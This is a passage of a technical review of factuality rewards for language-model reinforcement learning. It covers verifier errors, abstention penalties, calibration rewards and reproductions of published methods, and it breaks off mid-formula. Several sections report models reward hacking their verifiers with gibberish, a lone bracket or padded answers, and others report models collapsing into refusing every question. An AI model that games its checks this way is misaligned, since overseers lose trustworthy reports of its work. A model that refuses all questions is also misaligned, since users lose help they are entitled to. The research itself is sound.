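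A systematic error can be far more harmful. Egashira and colleagues, whose work is also in the review, trained models on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. With "Certainly" as the trigger, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it.

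The model also has to write the trigger before training can reinforce it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) therefore proposes measuring, before training, how often the judge accepts each faulty pattern and how often the model produces it. The paper's base model produced a trick from any of 14 known families in only 19 of 174,760 responses. At that rate, about one in 1,150 GRPO groups of eight responses would contain such a trick.

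Factuality rewards have less of this protection. Nonsense strings and stray keywords are rare in ordinary answers, but plausible wrong details appear in most long biographies. If a verifier tends to accept a certain kind of wrong detail, the model will probably produce such details from the start of training.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where a program could calculate the true reward exactly. A small model had to explain why an access-control system allowed or blocked a request, naming the features that determined the decision. One flawed verifier checked only whether the named features were sufficient to determine the decision, so it did not penalize the model for naming extra ones.

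After 150 steps, this verifier's score reached 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the true reward instead raised the true score to 0.87. In one late example, the model named eight features when only three mattered, much like padding a biography with true but irrelevant claims. Random noise in the reward only weakened learning. The team saw the same pattern with other models and settings, but the size of the damage varied.

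### A maths verifier that failed after 450 steps

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) compared verifiers that check a model's answer against a known one. Those that used hand-written rules almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected about 14% of correct ones, often because the answer was in an unexpected format. The same problem can affect factual questions, where a correct name or date may take several forms. If a factuality reward had that rejection rate and no false acceptances, the answer threshold would be 87% at λ = 3, and at λ = 9 answering would always have a lower expected reward than abstaining.

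The team had a small language model recheck the rejected answers so that some could be accepted. Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO using this two-stage verifier, averaged 57.3 on maths tests, compared with 55.0 using the rules alone.

They then fine-tuned the small model to judge answers better. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had not accepted, the share of correct answers it recognised rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of its accepted answers that were correct rose from 68% to 73%. But training with the improved verifier went worse. After about 450 steps, the verifier's reward rose sharply and diverged from the reward that GPT-4o gave to the same model's answers. The GPT-4o reward and test accuracy later fell steeply. Even the best model from that run scored only 55.6.

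The model had found answers that fooled the verifier. Some were a single symbol, such as an opening curly bracket, and others were long strings of gibberish. The team tested such tricks on many verifiers. Those that wrote out their reasoning before deciding were often easy to fool, probably because the trick could steer the reasoning. Verifiers that gave a verdict directly were much harder to fool. When the team trained with one of these, called xVerify, the reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout.

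The original small verifier was also easy to fool in these tests, although the model being trained had not exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspect that model was too weak to find ways to fool the verifier. A training run without exploitation is therefore limited evidence that a verifier is safe, especially with a stronger model.

### A growing share of undeserved credit

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied long answers to medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric, a weighted list of what a good answer should contain, and a language model, the verifier, judged which criteria the answer met. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, the weak verifier agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical criteria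 and 76% of scientific ones. The strong verifier agreed with the panel on 92% of both.

Every 25 steps, the team took the criteria that the verifier had begun to credit since the previous check and measured the share that all three panel members rejected.

| Verifier used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

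With the weak verifier on medical questions, almost two thirds of the new credit late in training was undeserved. The model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising.

The wrong credits fell into three groups. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the verifier credited something that the answer implied or left out. In 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. The strong verifier made about one seventh as many of these errors, but in nearly the same proportions. A stronger verifier of the same kind may therefore reduce the number of errors the model can exploit without changing their types.

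The strong verifier also did not prevent accuracy from falling. On medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded responses for including something, and under 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. Adding a doubtful statement could therefore earn credit and would rarely lower the score, much as under a factuality reward with λ near zero. A more accurate verifier can't fix this problem, because it lies in the reward formula.

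### What carries over to factuality rewards

Neither verifier checked claims against retrieved evidence, so their error rates don't transfer to verifiers that do. Single symbols and gibberish are mainly a danger when a language model compares a short answer with a known one. In a claim-by-claim system, a lone bracket contains no claims and earns nothing from F/(T + 1), but it could earn the full reward under Binary RAR, which accepts anything the documents don't contradict.

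The rubric errors are closer to those of a fact-checker. "Bellevue Hospital opened in 1736 as a prison" is half right, and a verifier that credits partly satisfied criteria might accept it. Splitting the sentence into separate claims reduces this risk. Crediting what an answer only implies resembles RLEF's blind spot, since in both cases the verifier fills a gap in the text. When Binary RAR's developers had a factuality verifier rate answers from 0 to 10, the model exploited it directly by learning which writing styles the verifier scored higher.

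The maths result also matters for choosing a verifier, because a verifier that is more accurate on a fixed set of claims can be easier to exploit. An entailment model that outputs only a verdict, like RLEF's, may have an advantage over a language model that reasons first, but none of these studies compared the two on factual claims.

### Stronger and combined verifiers

A better verifier is the most direct defence. In one set of experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, training with judges that were 81% accurate or less made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. However, better verifiers usually cost more to run, and training calls them many thousands of times.

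Developers can also train a verifier to resist known tricks. Li and colleagues, also covered in the review, fine-tuned a judge on strings that had fooled it, and average false acceptances during training fell from 655 to 42 per run. A new search still found strings that fooled the improved judges 9% to 31% of the time.

Combining several verifiers helps less than expected because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading language-model judges provide only about two independent votes. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested groups of reward models, including entailment models on XSum, the collection of BBC articles used for RLEF. On XSum, the groups improved results only slightly, and training still made the summaries shorter and less specific, with fewer numbers.

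### Checking with something other than the training verifier

Exploitation raises the training verifier's score, so researchers can't detect it from that score. Huang and colleagues noticed the failure because GPT-4o was also scoring the answers, and Mahmoud and colleagues noticed it because of their panel. For a factuality reward, a second verifier should ideally use different evidence as well as a different model, because two verifiers that read the same outdated web page will both accept the same false claim.

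A second verifier can have its own weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which models trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict produced answers that also fooled the supposedly more reliable judge used for evaluation.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second verifier. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was removed. This difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. With the weak verifier, the difference stopped shrinking midway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. A developer could use this sign to decide when to stop training, but not to identify which claims were wrong.

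### Human audits during training

People can check a sample of the verifier's decisions. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, because a verifier's errors can change as the model does. An audit for factuality needs to cover accepted claims, to detect exploitation, and rejected claims, to estimate how much correct detail the reward is discouraging.

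Checking a modest sample of accepted claims can catch a serious problem. If 3% of accepted claims are wrong, a sample of 200 gives a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points, which is enough to detect a rise to 10% but not a rise to 4%.

Audits can also correct training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses how, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), wrongly accepted answers can become more common until average reward rises while correctness falls. In simplified problems with a single decision, using audit results to correct the updates reduced exploitation and increased correctness.

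With language models, such corrections may need to be very frequent. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one every ten steps meant that some runs that would have stalled permanently were only delayed. Preventing a complete collapse required a perfect check every two steps, and even then the model kept writing the trigger. People can't check claims at that rate, so human audits are more useful for deciding when to stop a run and repair the verifier.

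### Reward models that score unfamiliar claims low

A developer can also choose whether the verifier scores too high or too low when it can't determine whether a claim is true. Kang and colleagues argue that overly high scores do more harm than overly low ones, because a high score for a false claim teaches the model to make more false claims.

Running FActScore throughout training was too slow and expensive, so the experiments used reward models that judge biographies and plot summaries from memory. Like the language models in the other experiments, these reward models fall back on a default when the material is unfamiliar, and that default depends on the scores that unfamiliar examples had in their training data.

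The team trained one reward model on texts by GPT-3.5. Many of these contained facts that Llama-2 7B, the model underlying the reward model, hadn't learned. The reward model therefore learned to give high scores to unfamiliar material. The team trained the second reward model, which they call conservative, on texts by Llama-2 7B itself. Llama-2 7B is usually wrong when it writes about something unfamiliar, so unfamiliar material in these texts came with low scores.

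FActScore supplied the labels for both reward models, with 2 points for each true fact and −3 for each false one. That is equivalent to λ = 1.5, or a threshold of 60%. The team then used PPO to train a copy of Llama-2 7B with each reward model. On obscure subjects, the first reward model greatly overestimated the rewards, but the conservative one didn't. Training with the conservative one led to far fewer false facts and about the same number of true ones, on both familiar and unfamiliar subjects. The team also used FActScore to count the facts in the final results, so its errors could affect the comparison.

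In the threshold formula, a conservative reward model lowers f and may also lower s. If s fell below 0.6 for some group of obscure subjects, the language model would earn more reward by leaving out even facts it would have stated correctly. Answers do lose detail in the published examples. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the model with ordinary supervised training invented a small yellow dog and a boy called Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward described the show only as a series of short films featuring puppets.

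## Choosing the size of the penalty

With a penalty of λ for a wrong answer, answering is worthwhile only if the model's confidence is above λ/(1 + λ). Developers can choose λ by estimating the harm of a wrong answer, by training models at several values and comparing them, or by letting the reward vary with the question. They can also postpone the choice until after training by having the model state its confidence.

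### Starting from the cost of an error

Compared with abstaining, a correct answer brings a benefit B and a wrong one does harm H. On the standard scale a correct answer earns 1, so the penalty λ is H/B. Suppose an employee asks a company chatbot about an expenses rule. A correct answer saves the five minutes of asking a colleague, and a wrong one leads to a rejected claim that takes 20 minutes to sort out. Then λ is 20/5 = 4, and the chatbot should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right.

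Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, chose the same 80% target for assistants that answer from a company's documents. They trained nothing, but used λ = 4 to score three commercial products on 1,000 factual questions, each asked three times. They work for CustomGPT.ai, which makes one of the products. They also recalculated the scores with other penalties:

| Product | Correct (%) | Abstained (%) | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 4 | Score, λ = 9 |
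|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8 | 3.3 | 0.925 | 0.862 | 0.757 |
| Gemini | 96.8 | 0.2 | 0.916 | 0.793 | 0.588 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6 | 11.1 | 0.840 | 0.767 | 0.645 |

OpenAI's product came first at every penalty. Gemini and CustomGPT.ai swapped ranks at a penalty of about 5.6, which corresponds to a threshold of 85%.

That change of order depends on what counts as an error. The documents lacked the answers to 18 of the questions, and any answer to those was scored as wrong, even a true one. Gemini answered them in 53 of 54 attempts, and 33 of those answers were true. If true answers had counted as correct, Gemini would have scored about 0.70 at λ = 9 and CustomGPT.ai about 0.67, so the order would not have changed.

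Starting from harm lets people who know the application debate the figures before anyone trains a model. However, harm varies from question to question, and a single λ averages over all of them. The calculation also can't show whether a particular model can reach 80% accuracy on enough questions to be useful.

### Training a model at each penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) answer that question experimentally in *Honesty over Accuracy*. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, uses the standard three-outcome reward and trains a separate model for each λ. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The last column of the table, calculated from the others, gives each model's score per 100 problems in a use where λ = 3 reflects the true harm.

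| λ in training | Answer threshold | Correct (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) | Accuracy when answering (%) | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5 | 0.1 | 11.4 | 88.6 | 54 |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 93.3 | 69 |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8 | 8.2 | 6.1 | 93.4 | 68 |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 94.0 | 66 |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9 | 34.4 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 55 |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 reduced wrong answers by 5.2 points and correct answers by only 0.9 points. Raising it from 5 to 10 reduced wrong answers by another 2.5 points but correct answers by 19 points. About 88% of the answers newly withheld at λ = 10 would therefore have been correct, which is between the two thresholds, as the formula predicts.

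In the last column, the model trained with λ = 1 does best, although 2 and 5 are the values on either side of 3. Mohamadi and colleagues found something similar when they scored all five models at all five penalties. The model trained at the matching penalty scored highest in three cases, and one trained at a neighbouring penalty was narrowly ahead in the other two. The best training penalty can therefore differ from the harm ratio, and small differences in λ hardly matter. The team chose each run's best checkpoint using the same problems on which it reports results, so the scores are slightly too high.

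Models trained with low penalties abstained mostly on problems that the model trained without a penalty got wrong. The λ = 1 model usually abstained on 154 problems, and the unpenalised model solved only 33.6% of those, compared with 88.5% of all problems. But the λ = 10 model usually abstained on 878 problems, and the unpenalised model solved 75.2% of them.

A second experiment used medical exam questions from MedMCQA, on which Qwen3-1.7B was right half the time without a penalty. With λ = 2, it answered 21% of the questions and was right on 75.5% of those. With λ = 5, it answered 7%, with 87% accuracy. With λ = 10, it abstained on 99.6%. None of the medical models reached the 91% accuracy required for a penalty of 10, so this model is unsuitable for an application with that harm ratio. A third set of models, trained on logic puzzles, abstained on every puzzle at λ = 20.

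The sweep of five medical models took 138 GPU-hours in total, after a shared warm-up. Shorter runs would use less compute but can give misleading results. On the easy logic puzzles, the λ = 10 model abstained 97% of the time around step 80, but only 10% of the time by step 300.

### Why a good value does not transfer

Experiments by Jha and colleagues suggest that it is risky to reuse a value that worked elsewhere instead of running a sweep. They kept the rewards for correct and wrong answers at 1 and −1 and varied the reward for abstaining. The table shows how often each model abstained.

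| Model, warm-up and task | Abstention reward −0.5 (λ = 0.33) | −0.25 (λ = 0.6) | 0 (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 2B, no warm-up, medical | 0% | 7% | 78% |
| Granite 2B, random warm-up, medical | 3% | 21% | 73% |
| Granite 2B, targeted warm-up, medical | 4% | 8% | 7% |
| Granite 2B, targeted warm-up, maths | 44% | 81% | 96% |
| Qwen3-4B, no warm-up, medical | 0% | 6.5% | 16% |

The random warm-up taught the model to abstain on arbitrary questions, while the targeted warm-up taught it to abstain on questions it had previously got wrong. With λ = 1 in every case, the abstention rate ranged from 7% to 96%, which is too wide a range to be due to chance, even with small test sets.

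Jha and colleagues recommend an abstention reward between about −0.25 and 0.3. Granite without a warm-up abstained 7% of the time at −0.25 and 100% of the time at 0.3. Qwen3-4B abstained 41% of the time at 0.3.

The models' starting accuracy explains part of the difference. If a model is right on a share a of all questions, answering every question earns more reward than abstaining on every question only when λ is below a/(1 − a). Granite began at 46.8% on the medical questions, which gives a limit of 0.9, and Qwen3-4B at 67.5%, which gives 2.1. When λ is above this limit, a model can raise its reward by abstaining on every question. It may still learn to be selective, as the medical models in Reinforced Hesitation did at λ = 2 and λ = 5, although their limit was about 1. But a developer can calculate the limit before training and watch for collapse in any run where λ exceeds it.

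### Rewards for two kinds of mistake

When some questions have no answer, a model can err by answering when it should abstain or by abstaining when it should answer. *Omni-Persona* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these two mistakes should carry the same penalty. Its test gives a model four people's profiles, each with a photo, a voice recording and some text, then asks about a person whom the model often has to recognise from another photo or recording. In almost half of the 750 test questions, none of the profiles belongs to that person.

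They trained Qwen2.5-Omni-3B with three sets of rewards. A correct answer always earned 1.

| | Correct abstention | Needless abstention | Answer about a missing person | Answerable questions right (%) | Correct abstentions (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | – | 34.0 | 39.6 | 36.7 |
| Symmetric | 1 | −1 | −1 | 30.9 | 28.8 | 30.1 |
| Weaker abstention terms | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 39.1 | 8.4 | 24.4 |
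| Weaker penalties | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 40.9 | 26.7 | 34.1 |

The version with weaker penalties did best of the three, but all three scored below the untrained model overall. A model that refused every question would have scored 48%, so the overall score is a poor guide to usefulness.

The differences between the three versions are hard to attribute to the incentive to abstain. If the model answers correctly whenever the person is present, all three sets of rewards favour abstaining once the chance that the person is missing exceeds 50%. Something outside that calculation must have produced the different results, such as the model's frequent wrong answers to answerable questions, the way the algorithm rescales rewards, or chance variation between runs.

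The mix of training questions had a larger effect. When trained only on answerable questions, the model got 43.0% of answerable test questions right and almost never abstained. When trained on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, it got 24.3% of the answerable test questions right and abstained on 63.0% of the unanswerable ones. The training mix also mattered more than the size of the penalty in the Abstain-R1 experiments, so a developer should choose the mix before tuning the rewards.

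### Adapting the reward to the question and the batch

In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) let the reward for abstaining change during training. Their method, AWA-RL, trains an agent that searches Wikipedia several times before answering. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining earns r, so the answer threshold is r.

Before training the agent to abstain, the team measures how often an ordinary version answers each training question correctly. They call this success rate p, with a minimum of 0.05, and set a base reward for abstaining:

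b = 1 − p^γ

The setting γ, which the team calls the courage factor, lies between 0 and 1. Lower values make abstaining less attractive:

| Success rate p | Base reward, γ = 1 | Base reward, γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.02 |

As long as the agent's success rate stays the same, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when p is above b. That happens above 50% for γ = 1 and above about 25% for γ = 0.2. A fixed reward of 0.25 would give nearly the same threshold as γ = 0.2. The adaptive reward mainly strengthens the incentive on either side of the threshold. For a question with a 5% success rate, abstaining beats answering by 0.40 with the adaptive reward, compared with 0.20 with the fixed one.

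The second part of the method corrects the whole batch. Let m be the average of b over the batch, which is the share of abstentions the team expects, and let o be the share it observes. Then

r = b − (b + 1) · (o − m)/(1 − m) if o is at least m

r = b + (1 − b) · (m − o)/m if o is below m

For a question with b = 0.21 in a batch where m is 20%, r falls to about −0.4 if the agent abstains 60% of the time, so even a wrong answer earns more than abstaining. If the agent abstains only 10% of the time, r rises to about 0.6. The correction counters a collapse into abstention as it begins, but it can't help a GRPO group in which every response abstains, because they all earn the same reward.

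The benefit was clearest for Qwen2.5-7B trained without the warm-up on worked examples. With a fixed abstention reward of 0.05, the agent refused 99.9% of questions. With AWA-RL and γ = 0.2, it refused 24.6% and answered 45.9% correctly, compared with 49.3% correct when abstaining earned nothing.

After a warm-up, fixed rewards no longer caused a collapse, and the comparison was closer. The scores below are per 100 questions and come from the published averages over three question sets.

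| Reward for abstaining | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Score, λ = 0.25 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 43.6 | 1.2 | 44 | 12 | −76 |
| Fixed, 0.2 | 48.8 | 27.3 | 23.9 | 42 | 22 | −33 |
| Fixed, 0.6 | 43.8 | 14.1 | 42.1 | 40 | 30 | 2 |
| Fixed, 0.8 | 42.6 | 13.3 | 44.1 | 39 | 29 | 3 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 27.9 | 19.2 | 46 | 25 | −31 |
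| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8 | 15.9 | 38.3 | 42 | 30 | −2 |

Zhang and colleagues prefer γ = 0.2, which scores highest on their own summary measure. It also scores highest in this comparison when errors carry little weight. At λ = 1 the best fixed reward matches the best adaptive one, and at λ = 3 the larger fixed rewards score slightly higher. AWA-RL therefore seems more useful for preventing collapse than for setting the threshold.

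The reward is also open to an objection in principle, because it depends on how difficult a question is for the model, while a wrong answer does no more harm when the question is hard. A constant λ already favours abstaining where the model usually fails. If the agent gets better at a question during training, the base reward stays the same and can discourage an answer that has become reliable. Zhang and colleagues also warn that this reward could teach models to refuse more questions about minority cultures and less-used languages, of which models often have less knowledge.

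### Averaging over every threshold

Wu and colleagues at ByteDance found that a model trained with a different threshold in each prompt hardly responded to it. They instead have the model give an answer and a confidence q. The system shows the answer if q is at least the user's chosen threshold t, and otherwise abstains.

To find a reward for q, they began with a single threshold t. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and abstaining earns 2t − 1, so answering has the higher expected reward only when the probability of being correct is above t. They then averaged this reward over all values of t from 0 to 1.

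If the answer is correct, the system shows it for every threshold up to q and earns 1 each time. For every threshold above q it abstains and earns 2t − 1. The average is

q + (q − q²) = 2q − q² = 1 − (1 − q)²

If the answer is wrong, the first part becomes −q, and the average is

−q + (q − q²) = −q²

The squared terms are the Brier score, so the averaged reward is one point for being right minus the Brier score. This combination avoided collapse in the experiments by Tan and colleagues.

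If a model gives q as its probability of being right and the true probability is p, its expected reward is 2pq − q², which is highest when q = p. A reward with this property is called a proper scoring rule. For example, a model with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.25 points on average if it says 50% and 0.16 if it says 80%.

The method still requires a choice about how to weight the thresholds. It weights them all equally, but Wu and colleagues also tried giving more weight to those near 0 and 1, which leads to a reward based on logarithms. With either weighting, the user can set the threshold after training, so one model can serve applications with different harm ratios.

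On a set of very hard maths problems, Qwen3-4B was 39.5% accurate when trained with the Brier version, compared with 36.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Its stated confidence was also much closer to its accuracy, with a calibration error of 0.18 instead of 0.56.

The improvement carried over only partly to factual questions. On SimpleQA, the maths-trained model was right 5.8% of the time, and its calibration error fell from 0.82 before training to 0.46. With a threshold of 50%, it made the wrong choice between answering and abstaining on 46% of questions. At most 5.8 points of that can be correct answers it withheld, so it must have given wrong answers to at least 40% of all questions. Always abstaining would have scored far better at λ = 1.

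Mohamadi and colleagues compared their single-penalty models with a model trained on a similar confidence reward. They kept the confidence model's answers only when its stated confidence met the threshold matching the penalty. On MATH, the two approaches were almost equal with no penalty, and the single-penalty model led by 1.5 points at λ = 1 and 18.6 points at λ = 10. At λ = 10, both gave wrong answers to under 3% of problems, but the single-penalty model answered 62.9% correctly and the confidence model 42.7%. Many of the confidence model's correct answers had a stated confidence below the required 91%. The team did not recalibrate the stated confidences, and doing so on separate problems might have closed some of the gap.

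### Whether stating the penalty is enough

The simplest option is to state the penalty in the prompt without changing the model. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this with 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The prompts offered "I don't know" as an option and stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, or no penalty. On the 1,273 medical questions of MedQA, no model abstained in any of about 70,000 replies. The models were wrong 6% to 36% of the time, so at a penalty of 100 they would all have scored far higher by abstaining on every question.

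The 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, responded more to the stated penalty on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8% with a penalty of 100. The four newer models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but still not enough.

Training with the penalty stated in the prompt helps a model adjust to it a little. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on MATH with penalties drawn at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stated in each prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, while the rate for separately trained models varied by 34. A model that doesn't respond to the stated penalty is in effect trained with the average, 3.6, and a model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the model trained with varying penalties.

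The open models in the study by Moon were often inconsistent about when to answer. Some versions made inconsistent decisions on up to 40% of the questions, such as abstaining at a low threshold and answering the same question at a higher one. At a stated threshold of 75%, all 12 versions scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

### Training the model or filtering its answers

A developer can also apply the threshold outside the model. The system asks the model whether its answer is true, converts the result to a probability using questions with known answers, and shows the answer only if that probability is high enough. Raising the threshold can therefore never increase the number of answers shown. But the conversion may not work well on other questions. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and used it on PopQA at a threshold of 75%, this method scored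 lower than telling the models that they could reply "I abstain".

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) studied filters and trained abstention on the same model, Qwen3-14B. They used a filter like the one described above and a selector, a small add-on trained on 8,000 of the model's answers to predict which were correct. Separately, they used four variants of reinforcement learning to train the model to abstain. They tested every method at thresholds of 65% and 85%, which the reinforcement learning had not used.

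| TriviaQA, average of both thresholds | Filter | Selector |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered (%) | 20.2 | 30.9 |
| Errors among answers (%) | 23.0 | 14.5 |
| Right answers per 100 questions | 15.6 | 26.4 |
| Wrong answers per 100 questions | 4.6 | 4.5 |

The selector gave about 11 more right answers per 100 questions than the filter, with almost no change in the number of wrong answers. The changes to reinforcement learning brought no consistent gains, including one that made the reward depend on the threshold in the prompt instead of a fixed 75%. On NQ-Open, a different question set, the selector scored higher than the filter but lower than always abstaining.

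This is weak evidence against training the model itself, because each reinforcement learning run used only 504 questions, while the selector used 2,000. In the MATH experiments, where training was longer, models trained for one penalty did better than a confidence threshold. A filter or selector is still a sensible first step, because it leaves the model unchanged and lets a developer change λ without retraining.

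### A worked choice

Suppose the museum with the outdated leaflet trains a chatbot on its documents. A correct answer saves a visitor a five-minute phone call. One in four visitors who get a wrong answer loses an hour on a wasted trip, so the average loss from a wrong answer is 15 minutes. The harm ratio is 15/5, which gives λ = 3 and a threshold of 75%.

The next step is to check the verifier. Staff collect 200 correct answers and 200 wrong ones, and find that the verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. With those error rates, a penalty of 3 would demand 81% confidence instead of 75%. To get a true threshold T, the museum should set the penalty for a threshold of

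t = f + T(s − f)

where s and f are the shares of correct and wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Here t is 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.70, so the training penalty should be 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3. With 200 answers of each kind, s and f are uncertain by about four percentage points either way, which leaves the true threshold somewhere between 70% and 80%.

The staff should also check s for each subject. If the documents contain little about wheelchair access and the verifier accepts only 60% of correct answers about it, then t is above s and the model will learn to refuse every question on that subject. The museum could add better documents or leave those questions out of training.

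The model currently answers 60% of visitors' questions correctly, so the verifier accepts 58% of its answers (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). Answering every question gives a higher reward than refusing every question only when the penalty is below 0.58/0.42, or about 1.4. A penalty of 2.3 is above that limit and could train the model to refuse every question, so the museum trains one model at 2.3, another at 1 and a third at 4.

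Staff then grade all three by hand on 500 new questions. They score them at λ = 3, because the correction to 2.3 was only for the verifier's mistakes. The results might look like this:

| Training penalty | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 10 | 32 |
| 2.3 | 55 | 6 | 37 |
| 4 | 40 | 3 | 31 |

All three models score above 0, which is what a model would get by refusing every question. The museum should also compare them with a filter on the original model. The model trained with a penalty of 2.3 has the highest score, but with 500 questions, each score has a margin of error of 7 to 10 points. The museum would need to grade several thousand answers to tell the three apart, or it could choose based on how many phone calls its front desk can handle.

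## Whether the reported gains hold up under independent testing

Most results for factuality rewards come from the teams that designed the rewards, and each team chose its own starting model, test questions and scoring. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five methods. They rebuilt each method as closely as they could in its original set-up, then used each one to train the same starting model and ran the same tests on the resulting models.

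| Method | Algorithm | What training favours |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | DPO | Answers with a larger share of supported claims |
| FactAlign | KTO | Answers and sentences that pass a factuality cut-off |
| KnowRL | GRPO | Correct answers, then refusals |
| Meta reward, from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* | Variant of GRPO | Supported claims, with a small bonus for relevance |
| FAITH | PPO | Correct short answers |

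None of the five reproduced in full. In the shared tests, only two improvements over the untrained model were statistically significant on the main measures. One was a gain of 1.7 points on a single score, and the other was a high precision score for a model that wrote biographies about three words long.

### What survived in the original set-ups

The gain published in *FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) came mostly from longer answers. Huang and Chen used KTO, an algorithm that needs only a good or bad label for each answer, not a pair of answers to compare. They labelled an answer good if its F1 was above 0.75, with K = 100 supported claims expected. They also labelled each sentence, counting it as good only if Wikipedia supported every claim in it. They ran three rounds of sampling, labelling and training.

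For Gemma-2B, a small Google model, F1 rose from 61.7 to 86.5, but precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. The number of claims per answer doubled, from 67 to 135. If the answers had stayed the same length, that rise in precision would have added about two points to F1.

Amatya and colleagues tested the version of FactAlign that its developers had trained from Llama-3-8B and released. Its F1 was 2.7 points higher than the original Llama model's, whereas the published gain was 7.3. Precision rose by 5.5 points, close to the published 6.6, and the number of claims stayed at about 46. With answers that short and K = 100, F1 depends mainly on length, so better precision does little to raise it.

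An independent retraining of Gemma-2B lowered F1 by 2.6 points, but it left out the general preference data that Huang and Chen mixed into training. The original experiments had also shown no gain without that data, because the model overfitted and often repeated itself.

FLAME's factual gain also reproduced in part. With Llama-2 70B, FLAME scored 2.6 points higher on biographies than ordinary preference training, compared with 5.6 in the original paper. The factual preference stage itself lowered FLAME's score slightly, from 54.6 after supervised training to 54.2, and the published score also fell at this stage, from 49.5 to 47.9. FLAME's advantage was that its score fell less than it did with ordinary preference training.

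The claim that FLAME does not reduce helpfulness failed to replicate. The rebuilt model won 37.7% of comparisons against the ordinarily trained model, below the published 51.2%. FLAME's reward models had not been released and the original judge was no longer available, so the replication used substitutes, which may account for some of the difference.

KnowRL's stable training run reproduced, although the other versions collapsed into refusals. The Meta reward showed the largest shortfall:

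| Precision (%) | Published, before and after | Reproduced, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25.9 → 47.1 | 35.8 → 36.9 |
| Alpaca-Fact | 60.2 → 79.7 | 61.9 → 64.7 |

Alpaca-Fact is a set of general instructions that call for facts. The number of supported claims fell on both sets, whereas the published training had raised it. But Amatya and colleagues trained for 400 steps instead of about 3,700, and trained only an adapter (a small set of added weights) instead of the whole model. The average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80, so the run had barely begun to optimise the reward and is weak evidence of what full training would do.

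### Why FAITH's answers shrank to a few words

*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to match a model's answers to its knowledge. It sorts each training question into one of four "knowledge states" by sampling six answers and checking whether at least one is right and whether all six mean the same thing. A model that answers a question correctly half the time would get all six wrong less than 2% of the time, but one that answers correctly a fifth of the time would get all six wrong 26% of the time. The "unknown" states therefore include some questions the model can occasionally answer.

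The team wrote the state into the prompt in words and fine-tuned the model to give the known answer. They then used PPO with this reward:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + state term

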